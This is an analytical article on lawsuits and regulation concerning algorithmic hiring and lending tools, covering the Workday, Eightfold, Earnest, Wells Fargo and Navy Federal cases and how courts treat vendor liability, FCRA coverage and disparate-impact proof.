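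The employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the ruling changed little, because applicants had been bringing such claims for years. That may understate the risk to the plaintiffs, because the appeals court in San Francisco has not settled the question in this case, and a decision for Workday would end the federal age claim, including the collective. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused because doing so would not end the case sooner, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported in July. Workday can raise the issue again after a final judgment.

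### California law for applicants elsewhere

The plaintiffs have partly protected themselves against that outcome by adding claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March, Lin dismissed these claims because the plaintiffs, some of whom live outside the state, had not explained the connection to California. They then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters and that the rejections originate there.

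Lin accepted this on June 22, 2026. Workday had argued that California could not regulate the screening of people elsewhere, but she held that a state can regulate conduct within its borders even if the person harmed lives outside them (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under this ruling, an Ohio resident who applied for a job in Texas could sue under California law if a model run from California rejected her.

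Workday had also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were. Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that medically examined new hires for employers. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. This matters for a group lawsuit because, if Workday's liability depended on its customers' liability, the plaintiffs might have to prove a separate case against each of hundreds of employers.

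The California claims may also change who can benefit from the age case, because the federal statute's opt-in rule does not apply to state-law claims. The plaintiffs can therefore seek an ordinary class for age as well as for race and sex. The state claims would also survive if an appeals court decided that the federal age statute does not cover applicants.

The June ruling let Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, add allegations to support her disability claim. She had not originally explained how software could detect either condition. The new complaint suggested that it could infer illness from medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools draw such inferences. She rejected FaithLinh Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because Rowe, another plaintiff, had never obtained permission to add it.

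Workday called the allegations false. It told Reuters that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and that they consider qualifications, not protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The point about protected traits is not a response to a disparate impact claim, which concerns a tool's effects rather than its inputs.

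### The fight over certification

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to train its AI to recognize desirable applicants, so the AI may reproduce past bias, Columbus' BIN 1230 reported. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse could have indicated his race.

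If the tool learned its preferences from each customer's staff, as the plaintiffs allege, that would plausibly explain a disparity. But the allegation could also make certification harder, because the tool may have learned a different preference at each company. One answer could cover all the applicants only if the tool were biased in some consistent way. The plaintiffs could argue that the training method is the common practice, but they would need to show that it produces similar results across very different companies.

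Workday responded on November 10 with two filings. One opposes the proposed classes, which would cover race, sex, age and disability, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the arguments. Workday says that the Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch tools came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organizations use its software. Workday argues that their recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

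In effect, Workday wants Lin to treat its customers like the store managers in Dukes. The comparison works best for what happened after the software produced a grade, and less well for the grade itself if Candidate Skills Match applies one method to every résumé. Lin could certify a class for one feature and not the others, or limit a class to the question of whether the feature has a disparate impact. Either would answer much of Workday's objection about different products, but later proceedings would still have to determine who lost a job.

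### The missing ages

Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused any disparity. If the defendant's account is correct, the age case has a serious gap, because the plaintiffs have to show a disparity between age groups and connect it to the software.

American employers commonly invite applicants to state their race and sex for government reporting, but they seldom ask for a date of birth, partly to avoid claims of age discrimination. When Lin certified the collective in 2025, she expected graduation years and work histories could often stand in for age.

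Mistakes in such estimates would usually make a real disparity look smaller. Suppose a feature recommends 30 percent of applicants under 40 and 21 percent of older ones, the two groups are the same size, and estimating age from graduation year misclassifies 10 percent of each. The group labeled younger would then have a recommendation rate of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 21 = 29.1 percent, and the group labeled older a rate of 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 30 = 21.9 percent. The measured gap would be 7.2 points instead of 9. With thousands of applications, an expert could still detect that gap easily. Applicants who leave out their graduation year are a harder problem, particularly if they do so to hide their age.

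### Employers that left the features off

Workday also argues from the plaintiffs' own declarations that its features did not cause the rejections. The declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Employers in both groups either rejected the plaintiffs or did not respond.

Comparing the two groups of employers is a good idea, because those without the features show what happens when the software doesn't grade applicants. But personal accounts are a poor way to make the comparison, since most applications fail with or without the features. Suppose a feature reduced an older applicant's chance of an offer by 30 percent, from 7.6 percent to 5.3 percent. Someone who sent 20 applications to employers with the feature on would expect about 1.1 offers instead of 1.5, a difference nobody could notice from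 experience. An expert would need roughly 900 applications to each group of employers for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

A proper comparison would also need applicants of all ages. If older applicants did worse than younger ones by the same margin whether or not the employer had the features on, the software probably wouldn't be the cause. If the gap were much larger where the features were on, the plaintiffs would have strong evidence, though they would still need to rule out other differences between the employers. The declarations can't support either conclusion, but they weaken any argument that a long run of rejections is itself a sign of biased AI.

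### Who has the proof that a model scored someone

To belong to the collective, a person must have had an application that the AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday's strongest argument may be that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined.

Applicants can seldom supply that evidence themselves. They learn that they were rejected but not what grade they received, and a rejection that arrives within minutes might come from a simple rule the employer wrote. Workday and its customers hold the records. At the 2025 hearing, Workday confirmed that it could see which customers had turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, find the grade that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. Only the employer is likely to know whether a recruiter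 looked at the grade.

Under one plan for the collective, applicants would have listed every employer they had applied to through Workday, and an outside administrator would have compared their lists with Workday's list of customers that had turned on the features. This could rule out people who don't belong, but a match would prove only that a model could have scored someone, because the employer might have turned the feature on after the application or used it only for other jobs.

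Based on the figures in Workday's filing, about 18 percent of the employers in the declarations had turned on a disputed feature. If applications went to employers at random, someone who applied to one company would have an 18 percent chance of reaching such an employer, and someone who applied to ten would have about an 86 percent chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of reaching at least one. This rough estimate supports sending notice to frequent applicants, but after discovery Lin may expect records showing whom the software actually scored.

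The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for the gap. They received Workday's customer list on October 7, 2025, but by January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any employers, according to the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). They had also left some of Workday's documents unopened for months. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and she questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people without more help. The lawyers blamed Workday for producing documents late, including material on its bias audits, and Workday did not dispute that it still had documents to hand over.

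In wage cases, the Supreme Court has long allowed workers to estimate their hours if the employer failed to keep proper records. The plaintiffs might ask for similar leeway, but their situation differs if the grades still exist. Lin could order Workday to retrieve them under the exception in its contracts. That would be fairer than either dismissing people for lacking records they never had or assuming that Workday's software scored everyone.

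Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, the people who joined can still pursue their age claims separately if they file in time. The jobs they applied for may have been filled years ago, and each person would need the feature settings from Workday, the grade from data the employer controls, and a recruiter's testimony about what happened next.

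## Eightfold: treating a hiring score as a consumer report

In January 2026, two rejected job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software scores applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. They argue that the scores are consumer reports, meaning information about a person that a third party supplies for credit, hiring or similar decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law, entitles people to see such reports and dispute mistakes in them. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Workday case, who have struggled to get the data they need, Kistler and Bhaumik don't have to show that the software put a protected group at a disadvantage.

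Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs do not need to prove bias. The proposed national class covers everyone in the United States whose job application went through Eightfold's evaluation tools, including people who got the job. A 28-year-old who scored 4.5 out of 5 would have the same claim as a 60-year-old who scored 1.

### The alleged file and the score

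The allegations come from the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the applicants' lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, based largely on Eightfold's own marketing, engineering posts and patent documents. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied in December 2025 for two senior product jobs at PayPal through links containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft for a job in "responsible AI" and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she sought through Eightfold. Kistler said in a press release, quoted by Built In, that it felt as if "an unseen force" was stopping employers from considering her fairly.

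According to the plaintiffs, Eightfold's "Match Score" runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. A language model compares the applicant's skills and past jobs with the posting, so it can match people who have done similar work under different job titles. Other models predict the applicant's future job titles and how likely she is to join a company of that kind, and estimate how closely she resembles the hiring manager and people who have done the job well. A final model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines these results into the score. The plaintiffs say employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates.

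Much of the case depends on where the information about each applicant comes from. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold supplements applications with information from public sources such as blogs, publications and conference records. Citing its privacy policy, they also allege that it takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. They allege only "upon information and belief" that it collected their social media profiles, location data and internet activity, which means they suspect this but cannot yet prove it. They say they had no chance to see or correct any of this information. They do not identify a particular mistake, which would be hard to do if they have never seen their files.

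The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which mentions inferences about an applicant's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". The quotation doesn't prove that the software estimates anyone's intelligence, because Eightfold may have copied the list from California's consumer privacy law. That law defines a category of personal information in almost the same words, and companies have to tell people which categories they collect.

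### The three definitions

The FCRA applies only if Eightfold and its scores fit three definitions:

- A consumer reporting agency is a firm that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties.
- A consumer report is a communication by such an agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, and that the recipient uses, or is expected to use, as a factor in deciding eligibility for credit, insurance or employment.
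- Employment purposes include hiring, promotion, reassignment and retention.

Employers use the Match Score to choose whom to hire, so it clearly serves an employment purpose. Its content probably qualifies too, since a person's skills and likely career are personal characteristics in the ordinary sense. Eightfold describes itself as a software company, but a company's description of itself should not matter much to whether the statute covers it. *Court grants in part dismissal of certain privacy claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2022) describes a case in which a supplier of customer risk scores to retailers had called itself a consumer reporting agency. The court still held that its scores were not consumer reports, because they had no bearing on eligibility for credit.

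The hard part is whether Eightfold itself assembles or evaluates information, or only sells employers a tool for doing so.

### The tool and its maker

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a July brief, the company denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) notes that Eightfold had already said it does not scrape social media.

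Eightfold's best precedent is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California. Richard and Kristin Zabriskie wanted to refinance their mortgage. Their prospective lenders used a program licensed from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, to check whether Fannie Mae would buy the new loan. Three of the program's eight reports wrongly treated the couple as having had a recent foreclosure. A jury awarded them $30,000, and the trial judge added more than $650,000 for their lawyers.

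The appeals court reversed, two to one, and the couple got nothing. The majority held that the lenders had assembled and evaluated the information by using the program. It reasoned that when someone performs an act with a tool, "the person is engaging in the act; the tool's maker is not". The dissenting judge thought Fannie Mae was responsible for what its program did, including collecting and evaluating credit data.

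Eightfold resembles Fannie Mae if it scores only what applicants and employers enter. The plaintiffs could object that an employer using a learned model relies on Eightfold's judgment about what makes a good candidate. But the Zabriskies also pointed to Fannie Mae's proprietary algorithm, and the majority answered that what lenders did with the algorithm was not evidence of what Fannie Mae itself did. The court in the Workday case took nearly the opposite approach, treating the vendor's contribution to the decision as one reason it was plausibly an agent.

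The comparison is much worse for Eightfold if it gathers outside data. Fannie Mae's lenders entered the borrower's details themselves and paid the credit bureaus for the reports, and the majority stressed that the program added nothing new about the borrower's creditworthiness. An employer does get new information if the score is based partly on an applicant's GitHub page that neither she nor the employer supplied. The majority's second reason was that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy. That doesn't help Eightfold much either, because Eightfold is not hiring these applicants, and it is hard to see what purpose its scores have other than informing employers about them.

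At this stage the court must accept the plaintiffs' plausible allegations as true, so Eightfold's denial that it uses third-party data can't settle the matter. The Zabriskie court, by contrast, had evidence of how the program worked. Kistler and Bhaumik could therefore survive the motion but lose later if discovery shows that the scores came from their applications alone. They filed in state court, but the case has since moved to federal court in Northern California, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

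### The CFPB's withdrawn circular on worker scores

The CFPB took a view close to the plaintiffs' in an October 2024 circular on "algorithmic scores" for workers. It said a firm could be assembling or evaluating information if it collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm, or if it generated scores using public data or data from its other customers. The agency rescinded the circular in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit models, FindLaw reported. The plaintiffs quote the circular at length without mentioning that it was rescinded.

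Courts never had to follow the circular, and the part about training data was always open to challenge. Every vendor of a learned hiring model trains it on records about people. If that were enough, a vendor would be a consumer reporting agency even if the only information its model received about an applicant was the résumé she had just submitted. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the plaintiffs would stretch developers' responsibility too far and that legislators should decide the matter. This objection is fair against a claim based on training data, but weaker against a claim that Eightfold collected facts about a particular applicant and passed its conclusions to an employer, which is close to what the background-check firms of 1970 did.

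### What employers and Eightfold would have to do

If the scores are consumer reports, both the employer and Eightfold have duties:

| When | What the FCRA requires | Who is responsible | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the employer gets a report | A separate written disclosure and the applicant's authorization | Employer | They got no such disclosure and authorized no report |
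| Before the agency supplies it | The employer's certification that it follows the rules | Agency, which must obtain it | Eightfold obtained none |
| Before a rejection based on it | A copy of the report and a description of the applicant's rights | Employer | They received neither |
| When the applicant asks | The information in her file and its sources | Agency | They had no meaningful chance to review it |
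| When she disputes an entry | An investigation and any correction needed | Agency | They had no chance to correct anything |

The plaintiffs sued only Eightfold, although several of these duties belong to employers. Those duties still matter to the case against Eightfold because an agency may supply a report for hiring only after the employer certifies that it has made the disclosure and will send the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. Because the plaintiffs never received the notices, they infer that Eightfold never asked for certifications. That is reasonable, but an employer could also have signed a certification and then ignored it. Eightfold's contracts should show which happened.

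Under these rules, the insurer could not send the claims handler an automatic refusal minutes after she applied. It would need her permission to obtain the report, and before refusing her it would have to send her a copy and give her time to respond. The rules are harder to apply to an employer that ranks applicants and reads only the top 50. The plaintiffs count a low ranking as an adverse action, so an employer with 10,000 applicants might have to send thousands of reports before a recruiter opened any applications. A judge may hesitate to read the statute that way, although the employer could avoid the burden by not buying the scores.

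### From $100 to $1 billion

Someone harmed by a negligent violation of the FCRA can recover only actual losses, which are hard to prove for a job she might not have got anyway. For a willful violation, the statute allows damages of $100 to $1,000 without proof of the amount lost, and punitive damages on top. Nobody outside Eightfold knows how many people the class would include, and the plaintiffs allege only that there are more than 100. If there were a million, the statutory damages would be

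1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million at the minimum, and
1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion at the maximum.

In August 2026, a federal judge in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement over a coding error that allegedly changed some people's credit scores for about three weeks, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Unlike those plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik so far cannot point to a specific error or to a defendant that is plainly a consumer reporting agency.

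The plaintiffs may find it as hard to prove that Eightfold violated the FCRA willfully as to prove that it meets the statute's definitions. In Safeco v. Burr (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate the FCRA willfully if it follows a reasonable but mistaken reading of an unclear provision. The Court considered whether an appeals court or the responsible agency had warned the company against that reading. Eightfold can cite Zabriskie, in which an appeals court accepted a similar reading. The plaintiffs can cite the CFPB's circular, but it was in force for less than seven months. A court could plausibly decide that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency but owes no statutory damages for the years before anyone told it so.

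The plaintiffs also sued under a similar California statute and cite its minimum of $10,000 per person. The statute excludes class actions from that minimum, which would otherwise also come to $1 billion for 100,000 Californians. A Californian with a strong case might therefore do better by suing alone.

### Who was harmed

The class could also shrink because federal courts hear claims only from people with standing, which requires a concrete injury. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The class had 8,185 members with similar alerts in their files, but TransUnion had sent only 1,853 of their reports to businesses during the period in question. The Supreme Court ruled,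 five to four, that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the false alerts, because an alert that no business saw had not harmed them.

Only 23 percent of the class in Ramirez could still claim for the alerts. The same proportion of a million applicants would be about 226,000 people, with statutory damages of $23 million to $226 million. The proportion could be higher for Eightfold, which presumably made most of its scores available to employers, so more of its class would pass the test that most of Ramirez's class failed. But it could also be lower, because the alerts in Ramirez were misleading and damaging, and the Court compared the injury to defamation, whereas a score of 2 calculated from accurate information is not a false statement about anyone.

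The plaintiffs also allege an invasion of privacy and the loss of a chance to correct their files. The lost chance may be hard to prove for a whole class. In 2018 the appeals court in San Francisco held that a man rejected by the insurer State Farm had no standing to sue over not receiving his credit report in time, because nothing he could have said about it would have changed the result. If judges apply that reasoning here, each applicant may need to show that her file contained something worth disputing. People who got the job would find it especially hard to show an injury.

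Even a win for Eightfold on standing might not end the case. When a defendant has moved a case from state court and the federal judge finds no standing, the judge has to send it back instead of dismissing it. State courts don't have to follow the federal standing rule. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in his Ramirez dissent that TransUnion's victory might only push such class actions into state courts. But plaintiffs may not do much better in California, where a state appeals court held in 2022 that people suing there under the FCRA also need a concrete injury.

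### What an applicant would learn

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants could find out what information Eightfold holds about them and where it came from. Suppose Eightfold had confused the claims handler with someone of the same name and recorded that she left her last job after three months. She could have the entry corrected, ideally before the insurer made its decision. The FCRA would not require the insurer to reconsider her afterward or hold the job open.

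An applicant who asks Eightfold for her file might not get the score, because the FCRA lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the files they disclose. She is more likely to see it in the copy of the report that the employer must send her before rejecting her, if the score is part of that report. Neither document would have to explain how the model weighed her information, because the duties to give reasons for refusing a loan do not extend to hiring.

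If Eightfold lost, it could also score only the application itself, which would bring it closer to Fannie Mae's position in Zabriskie. Applicants would no longer have to worry about mistakes in files they had never seen, but they would probably lose the right to a copy of the report. The claims handler would know what information the model had about her, because she had supplied it, but not whether the 14-month gap had lowered her score by half a point or not at all.

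## Earnest and Wells Fargo: who can challenge a lending model

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant learns the reasons for her own refusal but not how the lender treated anyone else. Finding out whether a lending model disadvantages a racial group requires comparing thousands of applications, and the lender holds the records. A state attorney general can demand those records in an investigation, but private borrowers have to sue to get them and need a judge's permission to proceed as a class.

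Massachusetts investigated the student lender Earnest and settled with it in July 2025. A month later, a federal judge in California refused to let a group of mortgage applicants sue Wells Fargo as a class. Since then, federal agencies have stopped treating unequal results as unlawful in themselves, so challenging lending models falls more to states and private plaintiffs.

### Earnest's college input and green card rule

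Earnest makes and refinances student loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office set out the allegations against Earnest, and the terms it accepted, in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the state files in court instead of suing. Earnest denied the allegations, and no judge ruled on them.

Earnest's early refinancing model was a scorecard with inputs and weights chosen by its staff, not learned from data. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because they went to different colleges. The state alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement contains no approval rates, so the size of the alleged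 effect is unknown.

Earnest might have had a defense. A lender can justify an input that has a disparate impact by showing a business need for it, and a college's default rate may help predict whether its graduates will repay. The state could then have argued that another input, such as the applicant's own repayment record, worked as well and did less harm. The settlement left the dispute unresolved.

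Until June 2023, Earnest's software also refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before they had submitted a full application and without considering whether they could repay. The state alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status where it affects their ability to collect a debt, but that is a weaker defense for a rule that refused people automatically. Like iTutorGroup's alleged age limits, the refusal rule was an ordinary written rule that an investigator could read.

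The human decisions were harder to reconstruct. Until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assess loan applications) could override the model's recommendations on approval and price, although Earnest's written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. The policy listed five pages of factors to consider but didn't explain how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. According to the state, applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and underwriters discussed their own biases in internal messages.

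The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate those earlier decisions. If so, the underwriters' preferences could have kept affecting applicants after the underwriters lost their discretion.

### Refusal reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest employees refused an application, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked the educational inputs that the models used, so an employee might have been unable to cite the college's default rate even if it had lowered the applicant's score. The state alleged that employees picked another reason when the right one was missing, and that the refusal notices were therefore inaccurate.

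Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without being able to see how that model had reached its result. The employee's explanation could therefore be a guess, even if it sounded sensible.

These problems are much simpler than the disputes over Shapley values and comparison groups. A better attribution method would not have helped an applicant if the menu did not include the reason the method identified. This part of the case also depends least on disparate impact, because a lender must give accurate reasons whether or not its model disadvantages a group.

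### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, which the attorney general may distribute to consumers or use for other purposes. The company may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank as an input, or automatically refuse people because they lack a green card.

The remaining terms address the state's claim that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The state also claimed that the compliance officer had never received the written certifications that company policy required for new lending criteria. Earnest must now test its models and automatic refusal rules every year and after certain events, such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction,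 how it used that prediction, and the result. It must keep documentation of each decision for four years.

This is close to what an expert needs to rerun a model, but the settlement gives access to the attorney general, not to borrowers. Earnest must also have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable and that the reasons in individual notices can be checked. These requirements are closer to Cynthia Rudin's proposal for readable models than Regulation B is, but they bind only Earnest.

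The settlement releases Earnest from the attorney general's civil claims over the past conduct. Borrowers can still sue, but they would face the same obstacles as other private plaintiffs.

### The software and the underwriters at Wells Fargo

In 2020, Wells Fargo approved 47 percent of Black homeowners who applied to refinance a mortgage and 72 percent of White ones, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. Wells Fargo did not dispute the figures but attributed the difference to legitimate credit-related factors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* reports that other lenders together approved 71 percent of their Black applicants. Wells Fargo's rate seems unusually low by comparison, but its applicants may have differed from those of other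 lenders.

Borrowers filed six lawsuits, which Judge James Donato combined. They alleged "digital redlining", an allusion to the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods, and blamed a centralized automated system that operated with little or no human supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) describes a more complicated process, based on the bank's account, which the plaintiffs did not dispute:

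- CORE, the system the plaintiffs had named, guided an application through the process and displayed information. It did not make lending decisions.
- A separate program called the Risk Engine applied business rules, such as a minimum credit score for a certain loan, and assigned the application to a risk class. Its largest component had 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes.
- Two scorecards, called Enhanced Credit Score, estimated the risk of default. Each fitted on two or three sheets of paper, and a person could calculate a score by hand.
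- A human underwriter saw some of these results and made the final decision.

The bank said the Enhanced Credit Score models did not use artificial intelligence. They were simple enough for an outsider to read, but the plaintiffs still had trouble showing how the rules, scorecards and underwriters together produced the gap in approvals.

### The missing link between the model and the refusals

The plaintiffs expected their classes to have at least 119,100 members. Their expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a regression and found that White applicants still had significantly higher approval rates after she adjusted for key underwriting factors. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, largely accepted the calculation but said someone would have to read at least a sample of files to learn whether the bank had good reasons for the refusals.

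Donato denied certification on August 5, 2025. He did not dispute the disparity, but he found no class-wide evidence that the software had caused it. The Supreme Court requires "robust causality" in housing cases, meaning the plaintiff must connect the disparity to a particular policy. Donato held that without that connection, the plaintiffs lacked the common question that Wal-Mart v. Dukes requires, because nothing linked the refusals closely enough to give everyone the same answer to the question "why was I denied".

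Final approvals alone may not reveal whether a bank's software or its underwriters caused a racial gap. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants have similar finances, and the bank approves 720 of the White applicants and 540 of the Black applicants. The software may have rated 800 White and 600 Black applicants as good risks, with underwriters approving 90 percent of the good risks in each group. Or it may have rated 800 in each group as good risks, with underwriters approving 90 percent of the White ones and 67.5 percent of the Black ones. The software causes the gap only in the first case. An expert could tell which case occurred by comparing the software's ratings of the two groups before the underwriters acted.

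The plaintiffs said the bank itself had identified three scorecard inputs that might act as proxies for race: serious past credit problems, the average age of an applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. Donato answered that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to prove causation. An expert could have rescored every applicant without one of those inputs and counted how many moved to a better risk class. This would have been stronger evidence about the scorecard than a gap in approvals, although it wouldn't have shown what an underwriter would have done with the new score.

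The plaintiffs' choice of class members may also have hurt their theory. To focus on creditworthy applicants, they proposed classes of people whom an automated system had approved but the bank had then refused. Wells Fargo's own scorecard had approved some of them. That scorecard is hard to blame for those refusals, since something later in the process must have changed the result. Donato did not rely on this point.

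The plaintiffs acknowledged that underwriters had some discretion, but argued that a policy can still have a disparate impact. They are right about the law in general, but discretion made it harder to prove that one policy had affected everyone. Donato compared the case with earlier ones in which lenders let employees or brokers adjust the price of a loan. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers' recruiters. The Wells Fargo ruling doesn't decide the Workday case, particularly since Donato noted that age collectives follow an easier standard than class actions.

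The Wells Fargo plaintiffs can still pursue their individual claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, and there seems to have been no successful appeal of the ruling. In a separate case, shareholders sued on the bank's behalf over alleged mismanagement, including discriminatory lending and hiring, and another judge approved a $110 million settlement in May 2026. The settlement requires a $100 million fund to help low- and moderate-income borrowers with mortgages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo's $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026). The fund may help some people whom the bank refused, but it doesn't compensate them for being refused.

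### Navy Federal and a class that seeks no damages

A class may have a better chance if it asks a court to change a lending process instead of awarding damages. Nine mortgage applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union, which mainly serves military families, alleging that it systematically discriminated against racial minorities. A judge in Virginia rejected their proposed classes before the applicants could gather evidence.

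On February 9, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, partly disagreed (ABA Banking Journal's *Fourth Circuit revives class action challenging Navy Federal’s mortgage lending practices* (2026)). It upheld the rejection of the damages class but held that the judge had acted too early in rejecting a class that sought only an injunction, a court order to change the credit union's conduct (opinion reproduced in Navy Federal Credit Union's *Application for first extension of time to file cert petition* (2026)).

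A class seeking damages must usually show that common questions outweigh individual ones, and the nine applicants lived in different states and had different experiences. A class seeking an injunction must instead show that the defendant acted on grounds that apply to the class generally. If one underwriting process disadvantages a group, a judge can order the lender to change it without working out who would otherwise have got a loan.

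The ruling lets the applicants seek evidence but does not certify a class. They could still fail for the same reason as the Wells Fargo plaintiffs if the evidence doesn't connect the disparity to a common process. Navy Federal asked in April for more time to take the case to the Supreme Court.

### When the contract rules out a class action

Many borrowers can't ask a judge to certify a class because their contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid group claims. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone. California had treated many class waivers in consumer contracts as unfair, but the Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode that rule. Two years later, the Court enforced a class waiver even though proving one merchant's claim would cost more than the merchant could recover.

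These arbitration clauses are a particular obstacle to disparate impact claims. To support a claim about one loan, a borrower would need the lender's records on thousands of other applicants and an expert to analyze them. An arbitrator usually has more power than a judge to limit requests for such records, and the result generally doesn't bind the lender in anyone else's case. In a 2015 study, the CFPB found that across the financial products it examined, consumers filed only about 25 claims a year worth $1,000 or less with the main arbitration provider. In 2017 the agency banned class waivers in many financial contracts, but Congress repealed the ban before lenders had to comply.

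Mortgages are an exception because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars lenders from requiring arbitration in home loan contracts. This helps explain why the best-known class suits over lending models concern mortgages. No similar general ban covers student loans, car loans or credit cards. A rejected applicant may never have signed a loan contract, but lenders can put an arbitration clause in the application terms. She can then dispute whether she agreed to it.

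Massachusetts could investigate Earnest and demand changes even if Earnest's contracts required borrowers to arbitrate, because an arbitration clause doesn't bind a government that never signed it. But borrowers have to rely on an official choosing to act.

### The federal rule that removed the effects test

Federal officials have become much less willing to act on disparate impact. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to deprioritize it, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule removing disparate impact (also called the "effects test") from Regulation B, effective July 21.

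Regulation B had recognized the test since 1977. Under the new text, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers only intentional discrimination. According to NCLC, a lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral fact as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Under this reading, Earnest's use of the cohort default rate would violate ECOA only if Earnest had chosen it to disadvantage a group, and Massachusetts did not need to claim that Earnest had done so.

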